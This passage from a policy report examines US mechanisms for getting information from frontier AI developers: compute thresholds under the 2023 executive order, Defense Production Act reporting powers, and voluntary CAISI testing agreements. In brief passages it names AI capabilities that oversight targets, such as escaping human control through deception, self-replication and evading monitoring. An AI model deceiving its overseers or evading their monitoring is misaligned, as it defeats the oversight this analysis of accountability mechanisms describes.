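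Inspectors then compare the records with what is in the building. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025). The CDC did 119 alone, the Agriculture Department did 24 alone, and they did 53 together. The program also denied 18 people access that year. Officials can refuse or withdraw a registration, and a laboratory that holds a select agent without one risks civil or criminal penalties.

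The weak point is that some laboratories don't register, sometimes because their staff don't know what is in the freezers. Since the rules took effect in 2003, officials have learned of at least 100 cases in which someone found select agents at an unregistered facility. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have added an explicit duty to report such discoveries. The select agent list can also lag behind, because a newly engineered organism can be dangerous before any official thinks to add it.

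### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Many of their ingredients have ordinary uses in products such as plastics, inks and pesticides, so the treaty allows civilian production but requires countries to report it. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 gave the US government the power to collect this information from American companies.

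Companies send their declarations to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office. A plant that produces more than 30 metric tons a year of a chemical on the treaty's lowest-risk list must declare it. The reporting thresholds for nerve agents and other high-risk substances are far lower. Companies report the past year's activity and, for many listed chemicals, their plans for the next year. Anyone building a new facility to produce the most dangerous chemicals must notify BIS at least 200 days before production starts.

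International inspectors can visit declared plants to check that the declarations are correct and that nobody is making undeclared high-risk chemicals. American officials accompany them. If a company refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant. The law also limits the release of confidential business information, which AI companies are also concerned about.

American companies sent their first declarations only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The system is probably the closest of these precedents to a reporting system for AI developers, since it covers legitimate businesses, includes questions about future activity and provides a way to check the answers. It works best for sites that officials already know about, because a hidden laboratory would not file a declaration and officials would need intelligence or a tip to find it.

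### How well the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear weapons and, to a lesser extent, chemical weapons require materials that inspectors can count. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large number of chips that training requires, but the same chips also run weather forecasts and ordinary business software. An inspector who finds 50,000 AI chips in a data centre therefore has to find out what they are being used for, whereas plutonium in a private garage would be a problem regardless of its use. The amount of computing needed to reach a given capability also falls over time, and copying a finished model, which is just a file, is far easier than enriching uranium.

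Frontier developers have no equivalent of the patent application. They do not need the government's permission to train a model or use it internally, and they can earn money from it without publishing how it works. A new law would have to create a filing requirement, as Congress did for laboratories and chemical plants, and define what triggers it. The name of a germ or the weight of a chemical is a reasonably clear trigger, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training, when staff may already be using it.

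Wallerstein attributed part of the cryptography review's early success to the small size of the field, which had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is a vastly larger field, but only a handful of American companies train the most capable models, fewer than the chemical plants and laboratories that already report to the government. Officials know who these companies are and could quickly contact all of them. This advantage would shrink if smaller companies learned to build equally dangerous models, or if developers released such models for anyone to download and modify.

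The government also had deep expertise in the earlier cases. It had built the first atomic bombs itself, and Inman claimed in 1980 that the NSA had already examined every new idea in public cryptography research. Wallerstein thought that the review depended on an agency as competent as the NSA, and that officials would struggle to judge individual papers in other fields. In frontier AI, the companies usually know more than the government, but officials know more about some dangers, such as nuclear weapons design, and can help test models for them.

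Researchers disagree about how much to borrow from these precedents. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argued that checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as past checks on nuclear weapons. Governments would first need secure ways to inspect chips without exposing company secrets, and an early system whose gaps they could close quickly. Baker was writing about agreements between countries, but a domestic regulator would need similar tools.

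The political scientist Michael Horowitz has compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which have military uses but are not weapons. On this view, a "born secret" rule for AI would cover a great deal of ordinary commercial research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse, but they support transparency requirements and incident reporting, which would let officials learn from the companies without deciding who may build a model.

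## The 2023 executive order's reporting rules for large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It was the federal government's first attempt to require reports from frontier AI developers as a class. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing and surveying industry in the national defence. Lawyers disagree about whether the act authorizes such a requirement.

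### What developers had to report

The reporting rules applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can do many kinds of task. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the version released to customers had safeguards.

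These companies had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangers, and what the company had done in response.

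The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run those tests, so a developer that did little testing would have had few results to report. The section also did not mention internal deployment or incidents.

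The order separately required companies, individuals and organisations to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. These clusters are groups of linked machines that can work on one training run. They had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but not what it was doing.

### The thresholds

The order set compute thresholds because a developer may not know before training how dangerous a model will be. These thresholds applied until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The order covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

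The reporting rules covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, so the threshold corresponded to roughly 100,000 H100s.

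Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that just met the threshold would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would take about 290 days, and the developer would still have to report the run even though the owner would not have to report the cluster.

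The biological threshold is far easier to reach. The large cluster would pass it in about 42 minutes, and 100 H100s in 29 days. The order could therefore have required a well-funded university laboratory to report a biological model.

### The 2024 survey

BIS already used the Defense Production Act to survey industries about matters such as supply chains, finances and research. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

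BIS briefly described the survey that September, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It mentioned companies that had completed the survey but did not name them or explain what officials had done with the answers. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

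### The proposed rule

The survey was a one-time request, but the order called for continuing reports. Under the proposed rule, a developer would have to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Anyone acquiring or developing a large cluster would have to do the same.

The email would only alert BIS, which would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

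The proposal changed several of the order's terms:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
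| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Subjects of reports | Training, weights and red-team tests | The same, plus other safety, reliability and national security matters |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume it, which can double the figure, so the new wording prevented arguments about which number to use. The requirement for a faster network would have excluded some clusters, but dropping the single-site condition could have covered clusters spread over several buildings. The additional subjects would probably have let BIS ask about internal deployment and incidents.

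Officials would usually have learned of a run from the six-month forecast before training began, because companies reserve chips for large runs well in advance. But a company that decided on April 16 to start a run on May 1 could have finished it by the end of May. Its notice would have been due on July 15, and its answers in mid-August at the earliest.

BIS could have rejected incomplete answers, but the proposal did not provide for officials to test models or visit data centres. The Defense Production Act mentions inspections and sworn testimony, which officials could have used to check what companies told them.

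BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The agency, which had already surveyed the industry, put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time each quarter. BIS also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed mainly at the next generation of models.

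The bureau invited comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how it should collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". Foreign spies who obtained its files would have learned where the largest clusters were and how each developer guarded its weights. In its response, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

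BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office. He rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Developers can rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of owning them. Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to give the provider the same information about their own customers, and the provider would pass it to Commerce.

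Until Commerce chose another test, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's conditions. This test was narrower than the one for American developers, whose runs counted regardless of which cluster they used.

This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden tied this part to an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity.

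BIS published the proposal on January 29, 2024, as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined the training reports with a requirement that providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, which a January 2021 order had called for. *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explained that the secretary could grant exemptions and impose prohibitions or conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

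The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal, arguing that it would harm a wide range of companies, internet users who value data privacy, and ultimately national security.

The cloud reports would not have covered a training run by Anthropic or OpenAI, because both are American customers. But a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so its records can be used to check what the customer reports. Section 4.2 did not create a similar check on American developers.

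### What a compute threshold catches and misses

A developer can report a training run in advance because it can estimate the run's size before it begins. For most language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10^26 operations. The developer needs the parameter and token counts to decide how many chips to reserve, so it has them before the run starts.

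Officials can also compare the reported number of operations with the size of the cluster and the length of the run. Because a run of 10^26 operations is expensive, the threshold keeps small companies from having to report without a special exemption for them.

The reporting threshold is based on training compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A very large weather model could exceed the threshold while posing little danger, and a model that is good at hacking could stay below it. This mismatch grows as training methods improve.

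Training after the initial stage, called pretraining, adds a further complication. A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, then usually goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks well. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the effects of the two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

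Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences in these scores may not mean much. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety risks.

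The proposed BIS rule partly addressed this problem by defining training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning, so a developer could not leave those operations out. But the definition did not make clear whether a developer had to add together stages that took place months apart. A company that kept updating one model might have argued that each update was a separate run. The threshold also excluded the computing that a finished model uses when it works on a problem for longer.

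### Claude models below the threshold

Kaplan revealed in the same article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to Radar Digital, these included models that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

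If the 2023 thresholds had still been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report any of these models individually, however capable they were. Officials would have received no notice of the training plans, no description of how Anthropic protected the weights and no test results.

The cluster duty could have shown officials that Anthropic had access to enormous computing power, but not which models it was training. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 7 × 10^25 operations would take about 20 days on a cluster that just met the threshold, again at 40% utilisation. The owner would have had to report the cluster's location and capacity, but not that Anthropic had trained a model on it. If Anthropic rented the machines, the report might have come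 from the cloud provider, since the order left unclear whether a company "possesses" a cluster that it rents.

Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 operations, while several models in the mid-sized Opus series did not. He estimated that the Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations by the formula above. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest the threshold would have divided Anthropic's products roughly by size.

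If Nesov is right about Mythos, the proposed BIS rule could have given officials useful warning. Anthropic would have had to report the run by January 15, 2026, if it was planned or under way by then. That was more than five weeks before the company's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. Officials would have learned first about the run and its security, and probably about the model's hacking abilities only after Anthropic had tested it.

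A notice about Mythos might also have led to questions about smaller Claude models. The proposed rule defined a dual-use foundation model without a compute figure, and once a company had filed a notice, BIS could ask it about "any" such model. Anthropic could have objected that BIS intended the requirements only for models that met its technical conditions. A developer with no run or cluster above the thresholds would not have received any questions.

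Commerce could have lowered the threshold, since the order directed it to update the technical conditions regularly. But in 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that updates might limit the number of additional companies covered as the technology spread. BIS apparently expected to raise the threshold over time, while the Claude figures would be a reason to lower it. The threshold still matters because California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26 operations.

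A lower threshold would affect more companies. The large cluster described above could complete a run of 10^25 operations in less than three days. During debate over federal legislation in November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff at that level could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. He said leading models were trained with about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That may be true of the very largest models, but it is at least ten times the figure for most of the Claude models released that year.

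Anthropic would rather judge models by what they can do. Its proposal for pacing AI development combines tests of a finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring with measurements of how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. A reporting duty based on such tests could cover a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. But developers can't run the tests until they have a model, so officials would lose the early notice that a training plan can give.

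## Whether the Defense Production Act allows such reporting, and what the 2025 rescission left

The reporting rules in the 2023 executive order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies. President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025, but the statute stayed in force. He or a later president could use section 705 again, as long as Congress keeps renewing it and the courts accept that it covers AI reports.

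### The power in section 705

The Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows this as far as it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes collecting information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence.

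Before officials begin an inquiry, they must define its scope and purpose and confirm that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously. The government can also prosecute false answers under the general federal law against false statements.

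The act limits publication of a company's answers when the company asks for confidentiality or the president considers the information confidential. An official who wilfully leaks such answers faces the same penalties as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

Presidents have delegated much of this power to agencies, and the Commerce Department has used it for decades to survey industries. In 2011, it asked telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment and software in their networks and about security incidents. BIS still surveys industry regularly. In November 2026, BIS and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to wider use of 3D printing, as Newsroom America reported.

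### The argument for standing AI reports

The Biden administration made its case for using section 705 mainly in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024. The case depends on the claims that advanced AI matters to the national defence, that the president needs to know what the industry can do, and that he may ask for that information repeatedly.

The act defines national defence broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, directly related activities, and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models. The hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos Preview have since made it easier to argue that AI is linked to critical infrastructure.

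In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) objects that presidents have historically used the act to secure physical goods such as minerals, ventilators and masks, whereas AI is not in short supply and the 2023 order sought knowledge. Mehra also argues that the order relied on speculative dangers and on concerns such as bias and job losses, which have little to do with defence. But the passages she quotes on those concerns come from the order's general statements of purpose, while the reporting rules dealt with weapons, hacking, loss of control and the security of model weights.

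Other critics worry about how far the definition of national defense could stretch. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) accuses administrations of both parties of relying on an "ever-expanding" definition. President Trump used the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and President Biden used it to speed up baby formula production. Mehra thinks both uses exceeded the act's limits and therefore set no precedent for AI reports.

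BIS also relied on the 2003 sentence about industry studies. It argued that to judge whether American industry can supply the armed forces with AI, officials need to know which companies are developing powerful models and whether those models are safe, reliable and secure against attack. On this reasoning, even red-team results count as information about industrial capacity.

The usual reply is that the power to survey industry does not extend to regulating AI safety. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, describe the part of the act that contains section 705 as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest, and see its normal use as finding weak points in defence supply chains. But they were arguing against a plan to make developers submit models for government review before release, which would go much further than reporting. They accept that officials can use the act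 to demand testimony and inspect a company's records.

Whether the act allows such reporting would depend largely on what officials did with the reports. The act's main powers let the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and finance production. The link to the act would be clear if BIS used the reports to decide whether a military supplier needed more chips, but much weaker if officials mainly wanted to know whether a model was too dangerous to release. Mehra suspects that the Biden administration was gathering information for future regulation.

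Section 705 lets the president "require such reports" by regulation, which supports asking questions repeatedly because regulations normally impose continuing duties. But the requirement to define each inquiry in advance suits a single investigation better than an indefinite quarterly report. Congress separately provided for American arms exporters to report certain side deals with foreign buyers to BIS every year. Supporters of repeated reporting can cite those reports as a precedent, while opponents can reply that Congress explicitly provides for annual reports when it wants them.

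### How a court might decide

Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find powers of vast economic and political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant them. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Mehra thinks a court might have applied it to the 2023 order. Developers would have had to hire compliance staff and might have released products later, and AI was a major political issue, with state legislators introducing 694 AI bills in 2024.

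Mehra has no dollar figure for the cost, though, and the burden BIS estimated for its proposed reports was small by the doctrine's standards. A judge might still find AI politically significant enough for the doctrine to apply. Mehra also notes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations and might not extend it to a president's order. BIS's rule would have been an agency regulation, and so a more usual subject for the doctrine.

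The law also changed in June 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. BIS published its proposal less than three months later and could not expect judges to defer to its view of section 705. But the court also recognised that Congress can expressly leave some decisions to an agency, for instance by using the word "appropriate". Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion", though a judge would still have to decide the limits of that discretion.

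Mehra draws that limit from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision about an order President Clinton issued under a similarly broad procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the purposes of the law. Mehra would apply the same test to AI reports and require a specific threat and a concrete defence need.

She thinks a narrower order could survive in court. She expects that courts would defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would even accept an order requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on defence networks, which is more than the 2023 reporting rules required. She therefore objects mainly to the 2023 order's purpose and breadth, and less to the idea that the act can apply to AI companies.

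No court ruled on these arguments before the order ended.

### The 2025 rescission

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and actions. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he directed White House officials and agency heads to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening America's dominance in AI.

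The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect reports, along with the order's compute thresholds and its definition of a dual-use model. It did not change section 705 or the regulations that BIS follows when it surveys an industry. Neither of Trump's orders barred BIS from questioning AI developers in an ordinary survey.

The fate of the unfinished BIS rule is less clear. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still includes the rule's title in a list of BIS rules, but the listing does not show that BIS was still working on it.

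There also seems to be no public account of what happened to companies' answers to the January 2024 survey. The revocation did not itself require BIS to destroy them, and the confidentiality rules still apply because they come from the statute. Any answers that officials still have are almost three years old and describe models and computing clusters that developers have since surpassed.

### A power that keeps expiring

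Congress has always given the Defense Production Act an end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Another began in October 2025, after Congress missed the September 30 deadline, and ended in November.

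Renewals since then have been short. A funding law in November 2025 revived the act until January 30, 2026, and the annual defence law then extended it to September 30. The next stopgap funding law, whose text includes the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended it to December 11, 2026. The president signed that law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

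Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, four sections of the act continue even if Congress does not renew the rest. They restrict wage and price controls, protect companies that comply with orders under the act, allow competitors to make voluntary agreements for the national defence, and let the government review foreign investments. Section 705 is not one of the four, so AI companies' duty to answer questions would be in doubt during a lapse, though they could still make voluntary agreements under the act.

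If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government's power to collect information under section 705 would be in doubt. Section 705 grants that power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the termination clause ends the section along with most of the act. The government could argue that Congress meant officials to keep asking questions for two more years. A company could answer that the termination clause names its exceptions and section 705 is not one of them. A lapse would not excuse earlier violations, because the act preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over them.

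Congress had not passed another extension by December 3, 2026. That day, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining a new stopgap funding bill with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The last three renewals all came in stopgap or annual defence bills, so the combined bill could include another. The renewal might again be brief, because the White House had suggested a stopgap lasting until March 31 and some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

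### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

A longer renewal, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), is pending in the House. It would extend most of the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. It would also raise the penalties for refusing to answer but narrow what officials may ask.

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for a demand | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "Necessary" |
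| Information for industry studies | Collected "in order to" perform a study | "Essential" to perform a study |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer or for leaking | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal data | No specific ban | Officials may not demand it |
| Making regulations | Exempt from the general rulemaking law, with the act's own comment rules | General rulemaking law applies |
| Where companies can sue | Federal district courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
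| End date | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The change to the standard could matter more to AI developers than the larger fine, because it would delete the words that best support a broad reading of the president's power after *Loper Bright*. Officials would have to show that they needed a report, not just that the president thought it appropriate. Challenges would also go straight to the court that decided *Reich*, where the government would probably have to show a connection between AI reports and defense production.

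The limit on personal data is also broad, covering identifiable information whose disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Officials could still ask how many employees can access a model's weights, but demanding their names and background checks might be unlawful. A developer might also have to remove users' details from an incident report.

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to none in April 2026. As of August 13, no senator had introduced a companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, perhaps as part of a larger bill.

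### What a president could order now

While section 705 remains in force, a president could direct BIS to send every frontier developer a mandatory survey covering planned training runs, internal deployment, weight security, test results and incidents. BIS took 88 days after the 2023 order to send its first AI survey. It could probably move faster now, because it could reuse earlier questions and would be writing to only a handful of companies. A subpoena to a single developer about a particular model might take only days.

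A standing duty to report would take longer. Regulations under the act normally require at least 30 days of public comment, although an agency can issue a temporary rule without waiting if it finds the circumstances urgent and compelling. BIS would also have to consider the comments and defend its reasons. BIS still had not finalized its 2024 rule more than four months after proposing it.

Section 705 would let officials obtain answers, documents and testimony, but it does not expressly let them delay a release or approve a model. Ball and Frazier doubt that any part of the act would allow officials to demand the model itself. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of the company's models, not over reports.

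Any developer could refuse and make the government go to court, where a judge would have to consider the objections that no court has yet decided. The act's current end date would help the company. If BIS sent a survey on December 5 and allowed 30 days for answers, they would be due in January, more than three weeks after the act ends.

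## Voluntary testing agreements and the June 2026 executive order

Since 2023 the government has mostly gained early access to frontier models by asking for it. Developers have made public promises, signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department and accepted a review framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. None of these arrangements legally requires a developer to hand over a model.

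### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 agreements

On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, with outside help, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with each other. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and they set no reporting dates or penalties.

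In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. Meta had not joined by late June, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

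### What an agreement gives the government

Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This matters because a released model will usually refuse to write code to attack a power company, and its refusal doesn't show whether it could.

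Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified settings. An evaluator could therefore check a model's answers against secret information about weapons without revealing that information to the company. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

NIST's announcement mentions no minimum number of models, no deadline for submitting them and no penalty for withholding one. It refers to information-sharing in general terms, but does not mention training plans, weight security, internal deployment or incidents. A developer may volunteer such details, but CAISI cannot subpoena them if it doesn't. An agreement to test a model also does not give CAISI the power to stop its release.

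### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The main change was to the review period. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft had asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, but after industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, the final version cut the period to 30 days.

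The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), confirms the number 14409. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
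2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

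The order counts the fourth step's 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, though news reports often describe the step as 30 days before public release. Had the order applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the 30 days before its limited release on April 7 would have begun on March 8, by which time Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for 12 days. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer a single day.

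The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Under its last clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only that section of the order and does not mention reporting, so it does not affect section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The order cites no statute as the source of its authority, and it hardly needs one, since it imposes no requirements on companies.

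The order also shifted authority among federal agencies. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial models. Four weeks later, the order gave the most important decision to the NSA and a consulting role to the Commerce Department. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

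### The August 2026 framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the final version with a small group of companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details.

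*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. There appears to be no public list of signatories, and it is unclear whether anyone signed anything that day.

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| The June executive order | Public |
| The framework, including its rules on access and confidentiality | Unclassified, but withheld |
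| The list of trusted partners | Withheld |
| The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models | Classified; officials share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Officials from several offices carry out the reviews and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

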